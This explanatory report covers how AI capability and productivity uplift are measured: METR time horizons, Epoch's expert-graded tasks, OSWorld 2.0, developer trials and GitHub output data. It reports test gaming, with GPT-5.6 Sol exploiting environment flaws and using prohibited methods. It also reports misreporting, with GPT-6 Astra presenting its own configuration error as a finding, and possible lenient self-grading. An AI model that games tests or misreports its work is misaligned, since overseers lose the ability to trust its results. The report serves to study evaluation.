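For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests give a horizon more than six times as long. The figures are rough, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length and some horizons fall outside the range with good data.

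The description of these curves doesn't mention the 68% correction. If the researchers left it out, the maintainers' horizons are too short, since even the human fixes would score only 68%. Half of the human level would then be 34% acceptance. With a slope of 0.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reach that on tasks of about 17 minutes, a third of the 50-minute horizon from the tests.

A reduction by a factor of three to six would bring Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2 hours on METR's own suite down to between 20 and 40 minutes. The true reduction is probably smaller, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards, which leaves fewer requirements for a test to miss. Having expert reviewers judge only the benchmark more strictly would widen the gap between its result and the 3.5 and 19 hours from Anthropic's records, so a fair comparison would need equally strict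 reviewers for the chats.

Maintainers' scores also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is weak. The difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release, and the study couldn't establish whether the two kinds of horizon grow at different rates.

### When the agent breaks the rules

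An agent can also pass the tests without properly doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and found that it often exploited flaws in the test environment or used prohibited methods. It did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs.

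| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a 24-fold increase would take more than 16 months.

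Counting the rule-breaking runs as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it might have completed honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about its horizon. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

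This range depends partly on the model's tendency to break rules, and METR believes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model breaks them. Two evaluators testing the same model on the same tasks could therefore get different horizons because one explained the rules more clearly.

For someone who wants the work done, a repair that only makes the shop's tests pass is usually a failure, because customers still pay twice. In a record of real use, though, such a run counts as a success unless the user or the classifier detects the problem.

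### Work that only people can judge

For some work, nobody can write a good test in advance, so experts have to grade each result. Epoch AI has done this with its own staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

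A model that scores 65% has still failed the task, and it may have done less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low an output limit for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

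In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Part of this result comes from the choice of tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task before the October report because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch has since partly automated that step. The scores also reflect the standards of one small organisation.

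METR included work of this kind in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues note in their title that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure." In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

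The same account says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. It doesn't explain how a design can be above the bar without being useful. Perhaps the bar is competent work, and METR's staff, who design such tests for a living, would only use something better.

METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). The model completed some hard software tasks that no public model had managed before, but on a more open-ended research task it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. An automatic test can't easily catch such a mistake, because whoever writes the test has already decided what success means.

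Expert grading is also slow, which limits how much of it anyone can do. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days for its September evaluation. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. One was an open-ended research task that produced a written report. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

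### Partial progress and finished tasks

Longer tasks have more parts that can go wrong, so a model can do most of the work on each task and still finish very few of them. Suppose a model passes each checkpoint in a task with the same probability, independently of the others. Its average partial score equals that probability however long the task is, but its chance of finishing falls with every checkpoint added.

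| Checkpoints | Chance of finishing, 95% per checkpoint | Chance of finishing, 99% per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 27 | 25% | 76% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, measures both. Its 108 tasks involve operating programs and websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and each task has 27 checkpoints on average. In one task, the agent has to claim back an expense by finding the right amount in messy receipts, taking account of an email that arrives halfway through, asking the user about an inconsistency and submitting the claim. An agent that did everything except submit the claim would get partial credit, but the employee wouldn't be reimbursed.

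Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, had a partial score of 54.8% but finished only 20.6% of the tasks. On the longest tasks, the completion rate fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. Agents often forgot a stated limit, missed information that arrived during the task, or guessed instead of asking. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

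Claude Opus 4.8 was far from finishing most of the tasks it failed. If finished tasks get full credit, the unfinished ones must average about 43% for the overall score to be 54.8%. The table above assumes that checkpoints are independent, which is too simple, because an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 55% of the time would almost never finish a task. Claude Opus 4.8 probably did well on some tasks and got stuck early in others.

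A horizon based on partial credit would be much longer than one based on finished tasks, and might not exist if partial scores stayed above 50% at every length. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark. This is probably a partial score, because GPT-5.5 finished only about 13% of the tasks and the improvement would otherwise be enormous. If so, GPT-6 Astra could have finished a far smaller share of the tasks than 72.6%. The success rate measured from usage records also depends on what counts as success. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, far more sessions had at least partial success than verified success.

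### How a lenient classifier lengthens the horizon

A transcript classifier makes two kinds of error. It can miss real successes, and it can mistake failures for successes. If s is the true success rate, a is the share of successes that it labels correctly and f is the share of failures that it labels as successes, then:

judged success = a × s + f × (1 − s)

If a is 95% and f is 40%, a true success rate of 49% would appear as 67%, the rate Claude reported for chats. The errors also make the line flatter. When true success falls by one point, judged success falls by only a − f, or 0.55 points, because some of the extra failures are judged successes.

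Both effects lengthen the measured horizon. If Anthropic's chat line is at 67% at 3.1 hours and 50% at 19 hours, these error rates would put the true 50% point at about 2.6 hours, close to the benchmark's 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the classifier mistook only 20% of failures for successes, the true 50% point would be about 12 hours. These error rates are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published real ones, but they show that a classifier that counts failures as successes too often could account for almost all of the difference between the chat figure and the benchmark.

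Claude may have graded leniently, since it was grading answers it had written. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. That test used a different task and newer models, so it doesn't show how large the error in Anthropic's data is.

OSWorld 2.0 uses AI judges more cautiously. Its judges answer yes-or-no questions about the final result, such as whether an edited image meets a stated requirement. OSWorld 2.0 tests each judge's instructions on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar, and keeps the instructions only if the verdicts are consistently accurate. AI judges decide about 12% of the total score. A transcript classifier has a harder task, because it must decide whether the user got what they wanted without opening the finished file or running the program. It sees the result only if the conversation shows it.

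Anthropic could estimate its classifier's error rates by having experts judge a few hundred conversations that users have agreed to share, along with the finished files where possible. The sample would need enough long tasks, because faults are easier to miss in long work and the classifier may overlook more of them.

### Useful failures and satisfied users

Work that fails a strict review can still save someone time. In the 2025 comparison, METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make the agent's code acceptable, while the maintainers had taken 1.3 hours to do the work themselves. If describing the task and finding the faults took another 15 minutes, the person would still finish 21 minutes sooner, even though none of the agent's solutions had passed the review. Under the same assumption, code that passed the tests would take 26 minutes to repair and would save 37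 minutes.

These estimates are very rough. METR's researchers made them by comparing the agent's code with a finished human version, which someone with a new problem wouldn't have. The time saved also depends on how easy the faults are to notice. A maintainer can spot missing documentation at once and ask the agent to add it. Someone who received GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment would first have to find out that the surprising result came from a setting, and might have to run the experiment again.

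A person who will check and finish the work therefore needs to know how long that takes, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't measure.

Users can also be satisfied with work that an expert would reject. *DAYJOB* (2026) is a benchmark of tax work by Surge AI, which sells evaluation and training data to AI developers. In one example, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether it would be better for tax to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because sellers must have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. If the sale fell through and she didn't sell to another buyer by then, she could lose the tax break.

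Anna got a correct answer to her question and had no reason to complain, because she couldn't have noticed the omission without knowing the rule. A classifier that relied on her reaction would count the conversation as a success, but a tax adviser would probably say the work was incomplete.

For other requests, the user is the best judge. If someone asks for a birthday poem and likes the result, it hardly matters that an expert would dislike the rhymes. Chats contain far more such requests than software benchmarks do, so some of the higher success rate in chats may be real and not a result of lenient judging.

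In software, the person who asked for the work is often the only one who checks it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a set of statistics on public code, covers 230 agent-written changes that projects accepted in May and early June 2026. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44% of all the changes and for two thirds of those made with Claude Code. Projects accepted half of the Claude Code changes within 25 minutes. The sample is small, and developers may have read the code carefully before submitting it without leaving a formal review. But many of these changes never had to pass an independent review like the one METR's maintainers gave.

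## What experiments show about people's time and output

Uplift is how much faster people work, or how much more they get done, with AI than without it. It accounts for the time they spend writing the request, waiting for the result, checking it, and repairing or redoing the work if it is wrong. A completion rate leaves out that time, so it doesn't show how much time people save.

A time horizon isn't enough to calculate uplift. According to METR's note on the method's limits, researchers would also need to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, on tasks of a given length with a model of a given horizon. Measuring this requires screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools, which benchmark runs can't provide because they don't involve a user.

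### The user's hours on one task

The earlier retry calculation used a single figure for the user's time on each attempt. With that time split into its parts, the expected time for a task with one attempt is:

expected time = request + waiting + checking + (1 − p) × cost of a failure

As before, p is the model's chance of success. The time lost to a failure is the time the person then needs to finish the job. Waiting counts as lost time only if the person can't use it for something else.

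The table applies this to the shop's double-charge task, which takes four hours by hand. The older model has a 2-hour horizon and the newer one has an 8-hour horizon. Both have a slope of 0.6. All the other times are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model, small repair | Newer model, large rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Waiting | 10 min | 10 min | 30 min |
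| Checking | 20 min | 20 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Chance of failure | 65% | 35% | 35% |
| Cost of a failure | 4 h | 4 h | 6 h |
| Expected time | 3 h 20 min | 2 h 10 min | 4 h 8 min |

If the newer model makes a small repair, its longer horizon saves the programmer another 1 hour 10 minutes. In the last column, the newer model rewrites much of the billing program to fix the same bug. The programmer then has far more code to read, and if the rewrite is wrong, it takes two hours to undo before the four-hour job can begin. In this case the programmer would be quicker without the newer model, even though it succeeds almost twice as often as the older one.

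With those checking and repair times, a model would need a horizon of about 9 hours to match the speed of working by hand, and about 17 hours to beat the older model. The programmer could avoid losing time by asking for a smaller change.

### The 2025 trial

METR's 2025 trial measured people's time directly. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they took. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

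Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI, so the two groups should have been about equally hard on average. A difference in completion time could therefore be attributed to AI rather than to developers using it only for easier tasks.

The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) restates in a later update. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%.

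In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time prompting, waiting and reading the AI's output.

The developers' knowledge of their own projects may help explain the slowdown, because it leaves them less time to save. Suppose a job takes a newcomer 2 hours 20 minutes, including 80 minutes to learn the code, and takes a maintainer only an hour. The older model in the table would have about a 47% chance of completing it in either case. If the request, waiting and checking take 45 minutes, the newcomer's expected time with AI is about 2 hours, which saves 20 minutes. The maintainer's is 1 hour 17 minutes, which is 17 minutes longer than working alone.

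The 19% figure applies to models with horizons of about an hour, so it is a poor estimate of how current models affect the same kind of developer. The developers' misjudgment still matters because much of the later evidence relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The developers again submitted tasks before learning whether they could use AI, but METR now paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

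| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% reduction means a 100-minute task takes 82 minutes, so a developer could finish about 22% more tasks in the same time. Both newer intervals include zero, so these results alone don't rule out that AI made no difference.

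METR thinks the trial probably underestimates the time AI saved. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand.

Holding back tasks like these can hide most of the time saving. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40, so it saves 20% of the total time. If the developer submits all 60 of the first kind but only 10 of the second, the trial will show a saving of 7%, even if every measurement is accurate.

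Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to give up on the longest tasks, work without AI will look faster than it is. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers wrote different amounts of documentation and tests when they had AI, so the finished work wasn't always equivalent. Those who worked on something else while an agent was running struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

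The lower pay probably made it easier to refuse, though METR believes developers refused mainly because they expected more of AI. METR also notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI, whose uplift METR most wants to measure.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tested whether developers could predict which tasks AI would speed up. It found a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, which supports METR's concern about the tasks developers held back. The developer who appeared to benefit most had an estimated speedup of 25%, though the highest of 57 estimates may be partly luck.

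METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from more recent models. The measured times alone don't support a conclusion that strong. METR also relied on interviews and surveys, but the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed. Developers' refusal to work without AI is a different kind of evidence, because they were turning down paid work. It shows that they prefer working with AI, but people may prefer a tool that makes work less tiring even if it saves little time. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

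### Savings estimated from transcripts and surveys

Researchers can also estimate time savings from records of ordinary work, which don't require anyone to give up AI. METR's study of its own staff, by Amy Deng, used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, according to METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes. For each person and each day, METR calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

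If Claude Code helped someone do ten hours' worth of work in two hours, the factor would be 5, but only for the time spent with Claude Code. If the person spent the other six hours of the day in meetings and on work without AI, the whole day's work would have taken 16 hours without Claude Code instead of 8, an uplift of 2.

The time savings factor on a task is an upper limit on how much time AI saves, because people do different work when they have AI. Suppose a shop's programmer builds a sales dashboard with Claude in two hours and would have needed 20 hours to build it by hand. The time savings factor is 10. But without Claude, the programmer would have made a plain spreadsheet in three hours. If the spreadsheet would have served the shop almost as well, Claude saved about one hour, not 18.

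Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own analysis of the public code behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had AI judges estimate how long the work would have taken engineers without AI. Epoch AI explains that those engineers would have built less or something different instead of writing the same code by hand. Some of the code might have been too expensive to write at all.

A survey that METR (2026) published in May asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected this difference. Some of the extra output is work like the dashboard, which people do because it now takes little time, but which is worth less than the hours it would once have taken.

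With one wording of the question, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate refers to the period of METR's original trial, in which developers believed AI was speeding them up while it was slowing them down. The survey measured value, not speed, and among different people, so it doesn't contradict the trial, but respondents could be making the same mistake. METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalous answers, which shows that people answered consistently, but they could all have overestimated the benefit.

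### One research task, two models

In its February update, METR listed fixed-task experiments as one way to address the selection problem. Developers who don't choose their tasks can't hold back the ones on which AI would help most. Some might still refuse to take part if they could be assigned to the group without AI.

METR's November pilot also avoided this by giving all the participants AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved after eight hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

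The 1.8-fold speedup compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it isn't the total speedup from AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast.

A newer model can also help people reach the same result much sooner while improving their final result only slightly. Suppose the script takes 60 minutes to run. With the older model, people cut this to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. With the newer model, they reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, but the easy improvements are then used up, and by the end of eight hours they have reached only 17 minutes. They matched the older model's result 1.8 times as fast, but their final script takes just 15% less time to run. Which figure matters depends on whether the user wants to stop early or get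 the fastest possible script.

The measure counts only active human time, so an agent that works for an hour while its user is at lunch may add nothing to it. A newer model that needs less attention could therefore save people a lot of effort without finishing the task much sooner. That would save money for an employer who pays for people's time, but a team with a deadline may care more about how soon the work is done.

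The task probably favours AI. The script's running time immediately shows both the agent and the user whether a change helped. Slow checking accounts for much of the time in the last column of the double-charge table, and this task largely avoids it. Opus 4.6 had also done unusually well on benchmark tasks that involve optimising a program, so the newer model had a high standard to beat.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, longer than the eight hours people had for the task, but a better model still cut their working time by almost half. An optimisation task has no natural end, so a model that can reach a given score may still leave plenty of room for improvement. The pilot is good evidence that newer models can save people time on this kind of work, but it covered only one task, so it can't show how much time they save across a researcher's whole job. METR published the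 result as a research note, which goes through less review than its full research posts.

### More code, but few more releases

Even when AI saves time on one task, it may do little for the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study combined records of their work with data on which AI tools they used, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers, before and after the adoption.

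Researchers measured coding activity in commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few words or lines of code, raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of releases, the versions a project publishes for people to use, rose by only 30%.

The study did not randomly assign the tools. Some developers might have adopted an agent because they were about to start a busy new project, and matching developers on their past activity wouldn't fully correct for this. That could exaggerate the effect on commits, but it is less likely to explain why the same developers' releases grew so much less.

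Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, steps that still depend on people and limit total output. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code. If writing code becomes 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13 and the release takes 77, so a team can publish 30% more releases in the same time. Even if writing the code took no time, the other 64 hours would remain, and the team could publish only 56% more.

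Finishing one part of the work faster can also leave total output unchanged. Suppose the shop's programmer writes five changes a week, and a colleague has time to review five. If AI lets the programmer write fourteen, the shop still releases five a week and the rest wait for review. The shop benefits only if the programmer helps with the reviewing or the reviewer also gets faster.

The researchers' estimate of how well AI can stand in for human effort is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while a high value would mean that more of one easily makes up for less of the other. In a simple version of this kind of model, AI and human effort start with equal weight and output is:

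output = (0.5 × AI^(−3) + 0.5 × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the AI input rises from 1 to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24%. That is almost all the possible gain, since even unlimited AI input would raise output by only 26%. To get more, the team would have to speed up the human part.

Commits grew by 180% while releases grew by only 30%, so there were about 2.2 times as many commits per release. Slow human steps don't fully explain this gap, because if every release still needed the same number of commits, commits could have grown by only 30% too. Some of the extra commits may belong to larger releases or unpublished projects, and others may be small changes that add little. Releases could catch up later if much of the code is still unreleased.

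More app releases may not mean that people use more software. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. People have limited time for apps, so a new one may just replace an older one. They could still benefit if the new app is better, but total usage wouldn't show that.

The same problem affects attempts to infer uplift from how much code a company writes. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a lead author of the original time-horizon paper, argues from this that coding agents alone give the company's researchers an uplift of more than 2. The argument depends on the assumption that the code is as good as before and no wordier. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion.

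The GitHub data give some idea of how much that assumption matters. In those data, 2.8 times as many commits went with 1.3 times as many releases, roughly as if releases grew with the fourth root of commits. By the same rule, 8 times as much code would give about 1.7 times as much finished research. The true figure could well be above 2, because research differs from releasing software and Anthropic may have fewer people waiting on one another than a typical project does.
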